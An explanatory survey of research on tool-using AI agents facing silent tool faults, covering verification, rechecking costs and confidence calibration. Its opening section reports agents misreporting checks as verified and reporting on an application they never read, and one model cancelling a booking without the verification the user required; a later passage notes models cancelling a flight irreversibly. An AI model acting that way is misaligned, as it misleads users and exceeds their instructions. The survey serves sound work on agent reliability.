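Liu and colleagues describe several cases in which agents treated one check as if it were another. In one, Gemini 3 Flash had to match heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Two entries put the user in places about 7 km apart within 10 minutes, too far to walk in that time. The model called a verification tool that compared only the times, then reported that the timestamps were verified and fully aligned. The user could have driven, so the records might have been correct, but the tool had not tested whether they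 were.

In another case, the user had told an agent not to cancel a booking unless a particular tool verified the traveller, but that tool was broken. Claude Opus 4.7 read the user's account instead, treated this as verification, and cancelled the booking. GPT-5 tried the tool four times, got an error each time, and refused to cancel.

A third task required an agent to read a student's financial aid application, but the tool for reading it was missing. Gemini 3 Flash used another tool that only checked exemption records, then reported that the application showed no payment schedule. The researchers chose these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how often such mistakes happen. A builder can reduce the risk by having each checking tool return its verdict and a list of what it tested.

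### Five ways to respond to a doubtful view

| Response | Main cost | When it adds no independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the original | More time and tokens, and storage for the original | The agent reads it through the same faulty tool, or the original contains the false claim |
| Use a tool that fails differently | A second run, and time to resolve disagreements | Both tools depend on the same faulty step, such as one decompiler's output |
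| Run the thing and observe it | A safe test environment, and time to set it up | The run never reaches the behaviour in question |
| Ask a person | The person's time, and a delay | The person sees only the agent's summary |
| Decline | The user gets no answer | Always, because declining gathers no evidence |

Repeating the same call takes less effort than most of these, but helps only if the fault is temporary. Dip and colleagues tested this by sending every call twice and using the second result. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, when the fault affected only the first call, agents succeeded 60.4% of the time with the repeat and 39.9% without it. When the fault affected every call, they succeeded 27.0% of the time with the repeat and 25.6% without it. Repeating calls also duplicated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so a harness should repeat only calls that change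 nothing.

An agent can sometimes recheck a result without a second source. SilentGuard gets new evidence from the same API by sending different queries. An agent can similarly compare two readings of a document page, and grouping observations by source shows whether the second reading is separate from the first.

When an agent declines, it needs to say so. In 17.8% of the runs in Liu and colleagues' study where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but did not explain that anything was wrong. A more useful response names the value that the agent could not verify and what evidence would settle it. The agent also has to decide before it takes any irreversible step. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

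### When a recheck is worth its cost

A simple rule is to recheck when

probability of error × cost of error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice using a total from OCR text. There is a 4% chance that the total is wrong, a wrong payment would cost $500 to put right, and checking the page image costs $10. The expected loss without a check is

0.04 × $500 = $20

so the check is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the probability of error fell below 2%.

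This assumes the check always finds the error. If it finds only 40% of errors, it prevents an expected loss of $8 and is no longer worth $10. The same reasoning applies to declining. If the agent can't see the page image, and it costs $15 to pass the invoice to someone who can check it, the agent should still pass it on.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this rule. It compares the expected result of intervening now with that of continuing. Two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different responses, because an agent can easily close a file it opened by mistake but cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person.

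Whether an agent should withhold an answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under faults, SilentGuard reduced correct answers by 14.0 percentage points and wrong answers by 72.3 points. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.2 times as much harm as a correct one does good (14.0 ÷ 72.3). For questions that asked for a list of records, with faults the researchers had not designed for, that threshold rose to 1.9 times.

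### Why the probability of error is hard to estimate

A builder can count timeouts and error messages in a system's logs, but a silent fault looks like a success, so an estimate of the fault rate based on recorded errors will be too low. The uncounted faults may also be the most harmful, because nothing prompted the agent to recheck.

An average error rate can also hide differences between kinds of request. If an API ignores one misnamed filter, every request using that name returns wrong results, while other requests may be fine. An overall error rate of 4% would then overstate the risk for most requests and greatly understate it for a few. A separate estimate for each kind of request is better, but each estimate is based on fewer examples.

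### Estimating uncertainty across an agent's steps

The probability could also come from the agent's own confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence at each step does not give a calibrated estimate for the whole task.

In their example, one coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds, and each has a 50% chance. Multiplying those chances gives 25%, but the actual chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

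They also found that errors at different steps in chains of questions were linked in only one of four conditions, and only weakly. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, success at one step made success at later steps more likely for both models tested. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimated the agents' reliability.

In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

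*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares three kinds of confidence score for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. The first is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words in its actions, the second on a comparison of repeated attempts at the same task, and the third on the model's judgment of its own work. Comparing repeated attempts often worked best, but no method was reliable for every model and task.

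The results for scores based on word probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the steps. For one model on telephone support tasks, the first step's score alone gave 0.23 and the average over all steps gave 0.73, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the estimates had wide margins of error.

Bouchard and Chauhan did not measure uncertainty in what the tools returned. This is a serious gap for an agent that sees the world only through tools, because if a tool gives the same wrong result every time, repeated attempts may agree and produce a high confidence score.

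Two earlier methods, SAUP and UProp, carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next. SAUP weights each step by the agent's situation, and UProp separates uncertainty in the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP predicted failures up to 20% better than methods using only the final step. But these methods need repeated samples, word probabilities or labelled training examples, which builders using a commercial model often lack.

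*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that gather evidence, such as web search, can also make agents overconfident. It proposes training agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. Calibration alone would not solve the problem Dip and colleagues found, in which agents lowered their confidence but still gave the wrong count.

None of these studies tests how uncertainty passes through a chain of decompilers, OCR systems or summaries, but a builder can measure a particular chain's error rate by comparing a random sample of its outputs with the originals. In the invoice example, skipping the check makes sense only if the error rate is below 2%. To be 95% confident of that, the builder would need about 150 sampled invoices with no errors, because 0.98<sup>149</sup> ≈ 0.05. The estimate would apply only to similar invoices, not to one an attacker designed to be misread.
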